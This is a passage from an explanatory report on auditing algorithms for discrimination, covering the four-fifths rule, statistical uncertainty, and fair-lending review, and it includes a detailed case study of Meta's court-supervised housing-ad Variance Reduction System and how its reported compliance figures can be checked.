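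Even when the calculation is correct, the result of the four-fifths rule depends on which outcome the analyst counts. A bank that approves 95% of one group and 80% of another passes with a ratio of 0.84, although it refuses the second group four times as often. An employer that hires 2% of one group and 1.5% of another fails with a ratio of 0.75, although the rates differ by half a percentage point. *The Four-Fifths Rule for Assessing Adverse Impact* (2004) credits the rule with intuitive appeal but finds many ambiguities in its definition and use.

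Watkins and colleagues deliberately leave aside regulators' use of the four-fifths rule, where it makes the most sense. An agency that can investigate only a few employers needs some way to pick them, and a threshold of 0.8 is reasonable for that purpose, but meeting it is poor evidence that an employer's practices are legal.

### Practical and statistical significance

A gap is practically significant if it is large enough to matter, and statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one that large. The usual test for two selection rates divides the gap by its expected random variation:

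z = (s_A − s_B) / √(p × (1 − p) × (1/n_A + 1/n_B))

Here s is a group's selection rate, n is its number of applicants and p is the selection rate of both groups together. By convention, a z of 1.96 or more counts as significant, because chance produces a gap that large in either direction only 5% of the time.

If a bank had 100,000 applicants in each group and approved 56% of one and 55% of the other, z would be 4.5. The gap would almost certainly be real, but the impact ratio would be 0.98, and few people would call that serious. The lending example has the opposite problem when the groups are small, because its serious gap could then be due to chance. The next table keeps that example's approval rates and changes only the number of people.

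| People in each group | Approved | Impact ratio | 95% interval for the ratio | z |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 56 and 44 | 0.786 | 0.59 to 1.04 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 560 and 440 | 0.786 | 0.72 to 0.86 | 5.4 |
| 10,000 | 5,600 and 4,400 | 0.786 | 0.76 to 0.81 | 17.0 |

The interval shows which long-run ratios are reasonably consistent with the data. To find it, the analyst takes the logarithm of the ratio and adds and subtracts

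1.96 × √((1 − s_A)/(n_A × s_A) + (1 − s_B)/(n_B × s_B))

With 100 people per group, the data are consistent with equal approval rates and also with a ratio below 0.6. With 1,000 per group, the bank can be confident that its model approves group B less often, but it can't tell whether the long-run ratio is above or below 0.8. It would need about 24,000 people per group for the whole interval to fall below 0.8.

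The bank approved 560 people in one group and 440 in the other, and a claim about those decisions needs no interval. The uncertainty matters for claims about how the model treats applicants in general, including next year's.

### The burden of proof

An auditor who finds a ratio of 0.786 with 100 people per group could accurately report either that the bank has not been shown to be unfair, because z is below 1.96, or that the bank has not shown its model to be within tolerance, because the interval reaches well below 0.8. The result therefore depends on whether the bank has to prove that its model is within tolerance or someone else has to prove that the bank is unfair.

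Suppose the bank approves 56 of 100 people in group A, and group B also has 100 people. One rule requires proof of unfairness, so the bank fails only if the ratio of approval rates is below 0.8 and z is at least 1.96. It passes this rule if it approves at least 43 people in group B. A second rule requires proof that the disparity is within tolerance, so the bank passes only if there is 95% confidence that the ratio exceeds 0.8. To pass this rule, it has to approve at least 56. If it approves 43 to 55, it passes the first rule but fails the second.

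A rule that requires proof of unfairness favors organizations that collect little data. With 30 applicants in each group, a bank could approve 17 from one and 10 from the other, a ratio of 0.59, and the gap would still not be statistically significant. If the bank instead has to prove that the gap is within a set tolerance, small samples make this harder, so it has a reason to collect more data. The draft European standard on bias puts this burden of proof on the provider.

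Proving tolerance can take a lot of people, even for a model that is comfortably inside the limit. If R is the true ratio, the number needed in each group is roughly

n = 6.18 × ((1 − s_A)/s_A + (1 − s_B)/s_B) / (ln(R/0.8))²

The factor of 6.18 allows a 5% chance of passing a model whose true ratio is 0.8, and a 20% chance of failing a model whose true ratio is R. If the bank approves 56% of group A and 50.4% of group B, R is 0.9 and the formula gives about 790.

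| True ratio | True approval rates | People needed in each group |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.00 | 56% and 56% | 195 |
| 0.95 | 56% and 53.2% | 350 |
| 0.90 | 56% and 50.4% | 790 |
| 0.85 | 56% and 47.6% | 3,170 |

Collecting more data on the majority group only slightly reduces the sample needed from the minority group. Even with unlimited data on group A, the bank would need about 440 people from group B to have the same chance of passing at a true ratio of 0.9. Rare outcomes require larger samples. An employer that selects 10% of one group and 9% of another also has a ratio of 0.9, but would need about 8,500 applicants from each group.

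A firm with 50 applicants a year can't meet this standard, however fairly it behaves. When an employer's numbers are too small to be reliable, the 1978 guidelines let the agencies look at a longer period, or at the same procedure in similar circumstances elsewhere. A vendor that supplies many employers seems better placed to meet the standard because it has far more data than any of them, although pooling that data can hide the problem the audit is meant to detect.

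### Pooled data, subgroups and repeated tests

In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026), Sarah Bana, who co-wrote a study of pooled hiring data, explains that a model might favour a group for warehouse jobs and disfavour it for finance jobs, yet look balanced on average. For example, suppose it recommends 60% of group B and 40% of group A for warehouse work, and the reverse for finance. With equal numbers of applicants, the overall ratio of recommendation rates would be a perfect 1, but the ratio for finance jobs would be 0.67.

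*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses data from pymetrics, the hiring software company that let outside researchers audit its commitment to fairness. Applicants play online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish how at least 50 current employees play from how random people in its database play, then recommends the applicants who score above 0.5. The data cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

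Overall, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio is 0.90, well above the 0.8 threshold. The researchers then tested each position separately, counting adverse impact only where the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. They found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of the positions they could test and against Asian applicants in 5.3%.

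The affected positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants and 15% of those from Asian applicants. If the models had recommended both groups for these positions at the rate of the most-selected group, about 40,800 more applications would have advanced. Grouping jobs by occupation still hid most of these disparities. Management positions together had a ratio of 0.87 for Black applicants, although 5 of the 34 positions failed individually.

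An auditor who tests 772 positions with a 5% false alarm rate should expect about 39 positive results even if every model is fair. Bommasani and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the positive results. The auditor ranks the m results from smallest to largest p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large. The k-th result has a limit of 0.05 × k/m. The auditor finds the last result whose p-value is within its limit, then counts that result and every one ranked before it as positive. The correction cut the number of positions found to have adverse impact against Black applicants from 136 to 82 out of 772, and against Hispanic applicants from 46 to about 6 out of 748.

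The corrected count is better evidence about the vendor. But an employer with one of the other 54 positions can't rely on the correction because, as the researchers acknowledge, an agency might investigate that position alone.

Only about 40% of applicants in the study reported their race. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted the affected positions, since many had too few applicants of known race to test. Applicants who reported their race may also differ from those who didn't, which could raise or lower the ratios. The data cover recommendations, not final hires. They can't show whether any employer broke the law, because nobody has examined the business reasons for these models or the alternatives to them.

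Bommasani and colleagues recommend testing each position separately, which fits the 1978 guidelines' focus on the selection process "for a job". They note that the official example for New York City's hiring-audit law appears to merge data across employers. Testing by position is a sound way to find discrimination, but it can rarely prove there is none, because the average position had fewer than 90 applications from people known to be Black, and showing that a true ratio of 0.9 is within tolerance takes several hundred.

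Splitting the data by person raises the same problem. Suppose a model approves 60% of white men, 50% of white women, 50% of Black men and 40% of Black women, with equal numbers of each. It then approves 55% of white people and 45% of Black people, a ratio of 0.82, and 55% of men and 45% of women, which gives the same ratio. The model passes both tests, although it approves Black women only two-thirds as often as white men. An auditor who checks combinations of race and sex will find this, but the groups will be smaller and there will be more tests to run.

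A finer breakdown is not always better, either. In the earlier table that split the bank's applicants by debt, the gap between groups appeared only in the total. An auditor should therefore fix the level of analysis in advance, choosing the level at which decisions are made, and report the pooled figure alongside the results for that level.

### Moving a threshold to another population

A ratio of 0.8 is also stronger evidence of unfairness when the groups are larger. If a bank's model approves every applicant with the same 50% probability and an auditor compares seven groups of 100 people, chance alone will typically put the highest approval rate near 57% and the lowest near 43%, for a ratio of about 0.76. With 10,000 people in each group, the ratio would typically be about 0.97. A fair model would therefore often fall below the 0.8 cut-off with the smaller groups, but almost never with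 the larger ones.

*A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* (Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues, 2026) showed that geography can have a similar effect. Its metric compares pairs of people with similar merits who live in different areas, and measures the extent to which the person in the area with more members of the protected group gets the worse outcome. Some pairs will come out that way by chance, so even a fair system scores above zero, by an amount that depends on where people live and how outcomes cluster.

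The researchers tested this in simulated cities, where they knew which systems were fair. A threshold taken from one population and applied to another wrongly flagged up to 21.0% of fair systems, compared with an intended 5%. Setting the threshold separately for each population brought this rate to between 3.4% and 6.2%. The transferred threshold became relatively worse in larger samples.

Jafta and colleagues want regulators to standardise the procedure but let the threshold vary. Before anyone looks at the outcomes, the regulator declares which people are comparable and how much regional variation is legitimate. For instance, location is a fair basis for pricing flood insurance, but not for giving a borrower from a poor neighbourhood a lower rating. The auditor then simulates many sets of outcomes from a fair system in the same population and checks whether the real disparity is unusually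 large compared with the simulated ones.

The argument against borrowed thresholds is convincing about chance, but the proposed replacement misses most unfair systems. In the simulations, it caught 22.4% of them, compared with 27.4% before local calibration, so a clean result would be weak evidence of fairness. Local calibration also can't determine how much real disparity people should have to accept. A regulator could reasonably set the same tolerance for real disparity everywhere and vary only the allowance for chance by location.

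### Fair lending without an official number

US lenders have worked without a fixed threshold for decades. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews about how they do this with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors from dozens of organisations, conducted before the CFPB removed the effects test from Regulation B.

Every interviewee whose institution is subject to fair lending laws described a dedicated unit for complying with those laws. Reviewers typically start by rating a model's risk, which is higher the closer the model is to making decisions about customers. They then check the inputs for protected attributes and close proxies, and some institutions sort variables into green, yellow and red lists. The riskiest models, such as those that approve loans or set prices, also get a disparate impact review.

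The methods for that review vary widely. Lenders use impact ratios, standardised mean differences (the gap between two groups' average scores, divided by the spread of the scores) and marginal effects, which estimate how much group membership changes the chance of approval. Except for mortgages, they generally have to estimate race from surnames and addresses. One institution compares the default rates its model predicts for each group with past default rates, and considers the model low risk if it doesn't widen the historical gap. That institution might accept the ratio of 0.786 in the lending example, because the model reflects a real difference in repayment.

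A lawyer told the researchers that regulators had provided "no concrete, crispy, guidance" on metrics, and an engineer said that any reasonable method would do. Some interviewees wanted the CFPB to publish a number.

Lenders did this work more because of examinations than lawsuits. Financial regulators can send examiners into a bank without suspecting wrongdoing, whereas the EEOC relies almost entirely on complaints from people who believe an employer has discriminated against them. One lawyer said that the bank worried more about regulators "because we go through fair lending exams all the time". An engineer reported that firms mostly tested for race and sex, though the law protects other groups, because regulators seemed content with that.

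People who do fair lending work have reasons to describe it favourably, and Black and colleagues did not interview anyone from smaller institutions or state regulators. The praise for examinations is more credible because interviewees also made unflattering admissions. One lawyer, for example, said that without the legal risk "we wouldn't even do this review".

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

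When a model fails its review, many lenders look for a less discriminatory alternative. The 1978 guidelines apply the same idea to employers, telling them to choose, among procedures that are "substantially equally valid", the one with the lesser adverse impact. For a machine-learning model, someone has to decide how much difference in validity "substantially" allows, and that tolerance can determine the result. A hypothetical search for the bank might produce these candidates.

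| Model | Accuracy | Group A approved | Group B approved | Impact ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Current | 80.0% | 56% | 44% | 0.79 |
| Candidate 1 | 79.5% | 55% | 49% | 0.89 |
| Candidate 2 | 78.6% | 55% | 52% | 0.95 |
| Candidate 3 | 75.0% | 54% | 54% | 1.00 |

If the bank accepts no loss of accuracy, it keeps the current model. If it accepts a loss of up to one percentage point, it adopts candidate 1, and if it accepts up to two points, it adopts candidate 2.

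Most of the lenders in the study searched for fairer models by dropping one input at a time and retraining. Several interviewees considered this useless for complex models, in which other inputs can make up for the missing one. A few described larger searches, in which the firm trains thousands of models with different design choices and picks the fairest of those that perform within 1–2% of the best. The firm then needs to test the chosen model on new data, because the best score among thousands of models is partly due to luck.

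Other firms allowed no loss. Interviewees described modellers who rejected an alternative with a KS of 0.49 because the original had 0.5. KS is the largest difference between the true and false positive rates at any cut-off score. At the bank's current cut-off, that difference is 0.6. One vendor complained that modellers would argue over a difference of 0.000001 in AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random repayer above a random defaulter. A test set with 1,000 repayers and 1,000 defaulters has a million such pairs, so a difference that small amounts to the order of one pair.

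Another vendor pointed out that the same firms may let a model's performance decay by 2.5% or 5% before they retrain it. If they can tolerate a loss of that size when the economy causes it, it is hard to see why they could not accept a smaller one to reduce discrimination. A lender could reply that an avoidable loss still costs money, but it should then be able to say how much. The business side makes the final choice, and an executive may reject an alternative model and accept the legal risk.

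Fear of disparate treatment claims makes the search harder. Many lenders withhold racial data from the people who build models, and some also withhold the test results. One engineer described colleagues who were told to change a model but could not see the analysis they needed to work out how. One lender gives its modellers an automatic bias estimator but limits the number of runs, to keep them from inferring applicants' race by trial and error. Others use demographic data only to choose among finished models, a practice their lawyers accept more readily.

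### A fixed number or a flexible standard

A fixed threshold lets a company check whether it complies and lets an outsider show when it doesn't. It also gives the company a target. The company can adjust a model until the ratio reaches 0.81, pool positions until the bad results no longer show, or merge a badly treated group with a well-treated one. A company that sincerely tries to avoid adverse impact may still fail. Outside researchers funded by pymetrics inspected seven of its models and found that the company had constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact, yet across its positions many models had adverse impact on the people who later applied.

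A flexible standard is harder to game because an examiner can ask about whatever looks wrong, but it is also easier to weaken. In the fair lending study, one bank often skipped statistical tests for models with ordinary credit inputs, partly because the regulators' expectations were unclear. Other firms searched for alternatives mainly to have something to show an examiner. But the vagueness also allowed some lenders to replace the drop-one method with much better searches, which a detailed rule written ten years earlier might have prevented.

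A regulator can use a number such as 0.8 to trigger an investigation, provided the rule also specifies the unit of analysis, how to treat uncertainty and who bears the burden of proof. Deciding whether a gap is justified takes judgement. For less discriminatory alternatives, the regulator could require each lender to declare before the search how much performance loss it will tolerate, and to use the same figure it applies to ordinary model decay. The lender would still choose the amount, but would find it hard to defend a tolerance of zero.

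Either approach lasts only as long as an institution supports it. Black and colleagues report that before the CFPB changed Regulation B, it announced in a memo that it would stop bias assessments based solely on statistical evidence, which largely ended its reviews of disparate impact. The four-fifths rule is precise and dates from 1978, but it is guidance, which the issuing agency can withdraw without a vote in Congress.

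## A worked case: Meta's housing advertisements

The US Fair Housing Act forbids discrimination in housing but sets no numerical threshold for it. In 2023 the Justice Department and Meta agreed on one for housing advertisements, and a federal court oversaw Meta's compliance. The formula, the targets and several rounds of results are public, and outside researchers have tested the system with their own advertisements.

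### From the Fair Housing Act to a negotiated target

On Facebook, an advertiser chooses whom to target, and Meta's algorithms then determine which of those people see the advertisement. Meta had already stopped housing advertisers from targeting people by age, gender or ZIP code. But Meta (2023) acknowledged that people's interests and activity could still affect which groups an advertisement reached.

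In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act. It alleged that Meta had engaged in disparate treatment by designing algorithms that relied on protected characteristics, and that those algorithms had a disparate impact because they affected groups of users differently. Meta denied wrongdoing and settled immediately. It paid a penalty of $115,054, the most the Act then allowed, and promised to build a new ad delivery system.

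The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) defined what the system had to reduce but not by how much. Meta and the department had until mid-December 2022 to negotiate the targets. Without an agreement, the settlement would have lapsed at the end of the year, so both sides risked going back to litigation. They presented their targets to the court on January 9, 2023.

### Eligible and actual audiences

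The metric compares two audiences. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting choices and saw any advertisement on Meta's platforms in the previous 30 days. The actual audience is everyone in that group who saw the housing advertisement.

The metric counts impressions, meaning each time an advertisement appears on someone's screen. To set the baseline, the settlement weights each eligible person by the number of advertisements they saw in those 30 days, so heavy users count for more. The metric, which the settlement calls "variance", is half the sum of the differences between each group's share of the baseline and its share of the advertisement's impressions:

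variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − actual share|

Suppose that women received 60% of all impressions in the eligible audience and men received 40%. A landlord's advertisement then gets 1,000 impressions, 720 of them from women and 280 from men. The variance by sex is

½ × (|0.60 − 0.72| + |0.40 − 0.28|) = 0.12, or 12%

Meta would have had to move 120 of the 1,000 impressions from women to men to match the baseline. This quantity is called the variance, but it is unrelated to the variance that statisticians use to describe spread.

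For race, Meta adds up the differences for four groups: white, Hispanic, African American and other. As a result, the metric protects small groups poorly. If Black users make up 8% of the baseline and an advertisement reaches none of them, the variance can be as low as 8%, and the advertisement would pass a 10% threshold despite an impact ratio of zero for Black users.

The baseline also takes the advertiser's targeting as given, so a landlord who targets a mostly white area can have a variance of zero. The public documents also differ on the weights. Under the settlement, the weights are impressions of any advertisements, but Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023), the first report by the consulting firm that checked Meta's figures, describes them as impressions of housing advertisements. An outsider would need to know which description is right to recompute the figure.

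To reduce the variance, Meta built the Variance Reduction System (VRS), which changes an advertisement's bid for a place on a user's screen. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, explain that Meta auctions each place among competing advertisements. An advertisement's value in the auction is its bid multiplied by the estimated chance that the user will act on it, plus a quality score. While a housing advertisement runs, the VRS repeatedly measures the advertisement's variance and raises or lowers its bids for particular users. The VRS does not receive a user's race or gender, but it has learned from past data which adjustment is likely to bring the audience closer to the baseline.

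### Coverage and its targets

The targets apply to "coverage", the percentage of housing advertisements whose variance is within 5% or within 10%, so Meta did not have to keep every advertisement below a given variance. The targets rose in three stages during 2023. The table, based on the first Guidehouse report and Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), gives the first and last stages for advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions.

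| Variance | Target, January–April 2023 | Reported | Final target, from December 2023 | Reported, September–December 2023 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sex, within 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 94.8% |
| Sex, within 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 86.9% |
| Estimated race, within 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 82.3% |
| Estimated race, within 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 63.4% |

Meta met every target, including the slightly lower targets for advertisements with at least 300 impressions. Its margin above the target for race at the 10% level shrank from 5.0 percentage points to 1.3, because the target rose faster than the result. For sex at the 5% level, the result got worse. Guidehouse reported coverage of 89.1% for May to August 2023, and coverage fell by 2.2 points in the next period.

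The final targets allow 19% of these advertisements to exceed a variance of 10% by race and set no limit on how far they exceed it, so variances of 11% and 60% count as the same failure.

### Estimating race from surnames and ZIP codes

Meta took each user's sex from their profile, but it does not ask users for their race. It estimated race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines evidence from a person's surname and home area. US lenders also lack race data for loans other than mortgages and estimate it in much the same way.

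BISG starts with the racial make-up of people who have a given surname, which the US Census Bureau publishes for common names. It then multiplies each group's share by the fraction of that group's members who live in the person's ZIP code, and scales the results so that they add up to 100%:

Pr(group | surname, ZIP) = Pr(group | surname) × Pr(ZIP | group) / (sum of the same product over all groups)

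This assumes that, within a group, a person's surname has no bearing on where they live. The figures in this example are invented.

| Group | Share of people with the surname | Members per 100,000 who live in the ZIP code | Product | Probability |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| White | 60% | 2 | 1.20 | 36.4% |
| Black | 30% | 6 | 1.80 | 54.5% |
| Hispanic | 4% | 3 | 0.12 | 3.6% |
| Other | 6% | 3 | 0.18 | 5.5% |

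Based on the surname alone, the person is most likely white, but adding the ZIP code raises the probability that the person is Black to about 55%. Meta assigns a user to a group if the probability is above 50%, so it would count this person as Black. Even if the probabilities are exactly right, that would be wrong for about 45 of every 100 people with this surname and ZIP code.

Such mistakes can hide a disparity. Suppose an advertisement reaches 20% of Black users and 40% of everyone else. Among the people in this example whom Meta counts as Black, it would reach 0.545 × 20% + 0.455 × 40%, or about 29%. The measured gap would be about 11 percentage points instead of 20. Citing earlier work, Imana and colleagues also warn that ignoring errors in inferred race can lead an auditor to underestimate disparities in advertising. Guidehouse's first report gives no error rate for Meta's estimates,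 and Meta has no self-reported race data to compare them with.

A higher cut-off reduces mistakes but leaves more people out. At 60%, the person in the example would become "unknown" and be excluded from the race metric. To test the effect, Guidehouse created synthetic data from census surnames and ZIP codes, with randomly generated impressions. Without privacy noise, raising the cut-off from 50% to 60% increased the mean variance from 5.0% to 9.3%, and the share of advertisements within 10% fell from 96.0% to 59.5%.

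Both calculations used the same people and impressions, so the whole difference came from the method. Guidehouse considered a 50% cut-off reasonable because it matched practice in research, industry and regulation, but also wrote that 50% to 60% is a good range according to the literature. Two auditors could therefore have followed accepted practice and reported coverage figures more than 36 percentage points apart. Real advertisements might be less sensitive to the cut-off than these synthetic ones, but a target of 81.0% means little unless the agreement also fixes the cut-off.

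### What privacy noise did to the figures

Meta added random noise to the counts by estimated race to give them differential privacy. It wanted to keep anyone from working out an individual's estimated race from the counts, and to avoid creating a lasting record of users' race. According to Imana and colleagues, Meta added noise both to the measurements used to adjust the bids and to the data it reported to Guidehouse.

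To find out how much the noise mattered, Guidehouse had Meta process the synthetic data 30 times with noise and compared the results with its own noiseless calculation.

| | With noise (average of 30 runs) | Without noise |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mean variance | 6.7% | 5.0% |
| Advertisements within 5% | 32.9% | 54.2% |
| Advertisements within 10% | 85.3% | 96.0% |

A small rise in variance had a large effect on coverage because about 31% of the synthetic advertisements had a variance within one percentage point of the 5% threshold. For a single advertisement, the result could depend mostly on chance. One advertisement's variance ranged from 2.9% to 26.3% over the 30 runs, although its impressions never changed.

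The noise raises the average because variance cannot be negative. Suppose the noise moves women's measured share of the impressions up or down by 3 percentage points, with equal probability. An advertisement that matches its baseline exactly will have a measured variance of 3% in either case. One with a true variance of 12% will be measured at 15% or 9%, which averages 12%. Noise therefore inflates small variances much more than large ones.

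Meta used this argument to reassure Guidehouse that noise could only make Meta's results look worse on average. Meta also ran a simulation on real housing advertisements. It treated figures that already contained noise as the truth, added noise again 100 times, and found that coverage fell. But the argument depends on how the advertisements' true variances are distributed around the threshold. In the example, the advertisement with a true variance of 12% should fail the 10% threshold, yet noise lets it pass half the time. If most advertisements were just above the threshold, noise would raise coverage. In its later reports, Guidehouse accepted Meta's conclusion for a better reason, the actual distribution of variances in Meta's data.

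Imana and colleagues question whether the noise was necessary. BISG is public, so anyone who knows a person's surname and ZIP code can make the same estimate, and only a reviewer bound by confidentiality received the data. They add that Meta's documentation does not disclose ε. Guidehouse's first report refers to privacy parameters in the metrics agreement between Meta and the Justice Department, but doesn't give their values. Without ε, outsiders can't judge how much the noise reduced accuracy or how well it protected users.

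### What the reviewer could check

Meta proposed Guidehouse as the reviewer, the Justice Department consented, and Meta paid the fees. Under the settlement, Guidehouse could ask for any information it needed to verify compliance, and the court would resolve disputes over access.

For each housing advertisement, Meta gave Guidehouse a scrambled identifier, the dates, and the total impressions by sex and estimated race in both audiences. Guidehouse recomputed the variance and coverage, and its results matched Meta's to the first decimal place on all eight measures. This shows that Meta did the arithmetic correctly, but not that the totals were right, because Guidehouse had no access to data on individual users and impressions. According to Imana and colleagues, it also received no information on costs.

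Guidehouse filled part of the gap with synthetic data. It gave Meta records for about 10,000 invented people and compared Meta's estimates of their race with its own. Guidehouse counted 703 as Black, and Meta's runs averaged 686, a difference that Meta attributed to noise. A test like this can reveal faulty code, but it can't show whether Meta ran the code on the right records.

The tests turned up a fault in Meta's sampling. Meta measures the eligible audience for each advertisement from a sample, which is meant to include 6,000 users. While answering Guidehouse's questions for the third report, Meta discovered that its software often returned fewer users than requested. Between November 24 and December 31, 2023, about 73% of the samples were complete. Guidehouse estimated that the possible effect on coverage was smaller than the margin by which Meta had met its coverage targets.

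Part of that reasoning is doubtful. Guidehouse treated samples of at least 385 users as large enough, because 385 is the number needed to estimate a percentage to within 5 points with 95% confidence:

n = 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 385

But the settlement's thresholds for variance are 5% and 10%, so an error of 5 points could easily change whether a result meets them. With 6,000 users, the margin of error is about 1.3 points.

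The race figures also omit impressions if Meta doesn't know the user's ZIP code, if too few people live there, or if fewer than ten users are in the advertisement's audience on a given day. Guidehouse judged that these omissions were too few to affect the first period's result.

### An outside test with paired advertisements

Both parties described the system as a success. When the Justice Department announced the targets, it had concluded that the system would "substantially reduce" the variances. The US attorney said the resolution "sets a new standard". Austin (2023), writing for Meta in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*, called the first Guidehouse report another step towards fairness in the company's advertising. Meta also voluntarily extended the system to job and credit advertisements.

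Imana and colleagues tested these claims without access to Meta's data. They ran two copies of each advertisement, one declared as a housing advertisement, which switches the system on, and one undeclared. Leaving a real housing advertisement undeclared would have broken Meta's rules, so they advertised a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. Each copy had a budget of $20 and ran for 24 hours. They ran the test three times for each combination of the six advertisements and two attributes, which made 36 pairs.

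The researchers drew their audiences from North Carolina's voter records, which list race and gender. Each audience had 30,000 people, divided equally among Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Meta doesn't tell advertisers the race of the people they reach, but it reports their region. The researchers therefore took Black voters from some regions and white voters from others, and used region to infer race.

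The system reduced variance by race from above 10% to below 10% in all 18 comparisons, and to below 5% in 15 of them. Variance by gender had less room to fall because it was already below 5% for 15 of the 18 undeclared advertisements.

Outsiders can't see Meta's baseline, so Imana and colleagues estimated it from the average audience of the advertisements with the system on. This is partly circular, because advertisements tend to be close to their own average. But they could check the estimate separately using Meta's advertising tools. The accounts that matched the voter lists were about 43% Black, almost the same as the estimated 42%.

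In the same experiments, an advertisement reached 9.8% fewer people on average with the system on, and the cost of reaching each person rose by 12.0%. The compliance figures leave out both changes. The two copies of each advertisement went to separate audiences to keep them from competing with each other, so differences in competition from other advertisers could explain some of this. However, most of the pairs differed in the same direction.

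Imana and colleagues attribute this cost to the way Meta built the system. They also find gaps in the settlement, one of which is that it counts impressions instead of people. If the baseline is half men and half women, an advertisement that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times has a variance of zero.

The settlement also gives small and large advertisements equal weight. In a sample of about 33,000 political advertisements, which the researchers used as a stand-in for housing advertisements, the largest 19% received 79% of all impressions. Meta could in principle have met its target for race without correcting the delivery of any of these large advertisements. The researchers don't show that this happened, but they recommend separate targets for advertisements of different sizes, which would prevent it.

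The settlement also permits levelling down, where a company narrows a gap by making the better-off group worse off. In four of six comparisons for the hair product, the advertisement reached fewer people in both groups when the system was on. The variance improved even though the people no longer reached had lost an opportunity.

The system performed much worse on job and credit advertisements, to which Meta had extended it voluntarily. When the researchers reran the hair advertisement and declared it as a job or credit advertisement, Black users made up 55–60% of its audience, compared with 43–44% when it was declared as housing and 60–65% with the system off. The variance stayed above 10%. The test covered only one advertisement with three repetitions, but since the system was nominally the same, it suggests that a legally binding target made a difference.

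As an alternative, Imana and colleagues divided $20 equally among four separate campaigns, for Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and compared the combined results with those of a single $20 campaign that used Meta's system. Across 36 comparisons, splitting the budget nearly always reached more people in every group, at a lower cost per person. The higher costs therefore came from Meta's design and could be avoided while still reaching a balanced audience.

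Housing advertisers couldn't split their budgets this way themselves, because the settlement bars them from targeting by race or sex. Meta would have to do it for them, using its own estimates of race, and might then face claims of disparate treatment. Equal budgets don't guarantee equal audiences, and the researchers don't present the method as a finished solution.

*Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025) proposes that platforms ask users which advertisements for economic opportunities they want, instead of judging relevance themselves. The answers would give an auditor evidence of users' interests that doesn't come from the delivery algorithm. Such evidence was missing when Meta defended its job advertisements in Europe.

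### After court oversight

The court's oversight was due to end on June 27, 2026. Neither party's public pages on the case show what happened next. In December 2023 Meta promised to post future compliance reports on the page where Austin had announced the system. As of mid-July 2026, that page had no later update and no statement on whether Meta would keep the system running.

The public record of compliance stops before the end of the settlement's term. The Justice Department's page on the case lists five Guidehouse reports, the last covering May to August 2024. The settlement called for one every four months, so about five more should have followed. The page, which the department last updated in January 2025, doesn't show whether Guidehouse completed them.

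The Fair Housing Act still applies to Meta. But unless the parties or the court extended the settlement, Meta no longer has to meet a coverage target or pay a reviewer. The government's promise not to sue again over the same allegations, which lasted only for the settlement's term, has also expired.

Advertisers were still declaring special categories in late August 2026, according to a copy of Meta's help page archived by ConductAtlas (2026). This declaration previously switched the system on, and researchers could check whether it still does by repeating the paired test, at $40 a pair.

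## Checking a reported figure

Whether an outsider can confirm a reported figure depends on what the company shows them. Anyone can run a paired test on Meta's advertising system for $40, but recomputing Meta's coverage figures from the original records takes access that even its official reviewer did not have. A correct figure can also mislead, because a company may deploy a different model from the one it had audited, change the model after the audit, or use it as one step in a longer process.

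### What each level of access can establish

| Access | What an auditor can establish | What the auditor still can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Published summary | Whether the ratios follow from the published rates | Whether the rates are right |
| Aggregate data | Whether the metric follows from the totals, and how another formula would change it | Whether the totals match the records |
| Queries to the model | How the model treats inputs that the auditor chooses | Who really applies, and what staff do with the output |
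| Records of real decisions | What happened to each group at each recorded stage | Which person or program caused a gap |
| Model and training data | How the model reaches its results, and whether a retrained one would have a smaller gap | How staff use the model after release |

In the lending example, someone with only the bank's published summary could divide 44% by 56% and confirm the impact ratio of 0.786, but would have to trust both percentages. Guidehouse had Meta's totals, so it could check the formula but not whether the totals were counted correctly.

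An auditor at a higher level may still lack information available at a lower one. For example, an auditor who has the whole model but no decision records could explain every score and still not know that loan officers overrule the model more often for one group.

### Estimating a gap from queries

An auditor who can only query a model can send it a random sample of applications from each group and compare the approval rates. If both rates are near 50%, it takes about 770 queries per group to estimate the gap between them to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, and about 19,200 per group to estimate it to within 1 point.

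An auditor who chooses each query based on earlier answers may need far fewer queries than one who chooses them all in advance. Suppose the auditor knows that a bank approves everyone whose income is above some cut-off between zero and $100,000. The auditor first submits an application with an income of $50,000. If the bank approves it, the cut-off is lower, so the next application has an income of $25,000. Each answer halves the range, and after ten queries it is less than $100 wide. With income data for each group, the auditor can then calculate both approval rates.

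*Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) generalises this idea. Its auditor knows what type of model the company uses and keeps track of every model of that type that fits the answers so far. When the largest and smallest population gaps among these models differ by no more than twice the permitted error, the auditor stops and reports the midpoint. Until then, it sends the query that minimises the number of further queries needed in the worst case. No deterministic method has a better worst case, but choosing queries this way takes too much computing to be practical, so the paper also offers a randomised approximation.

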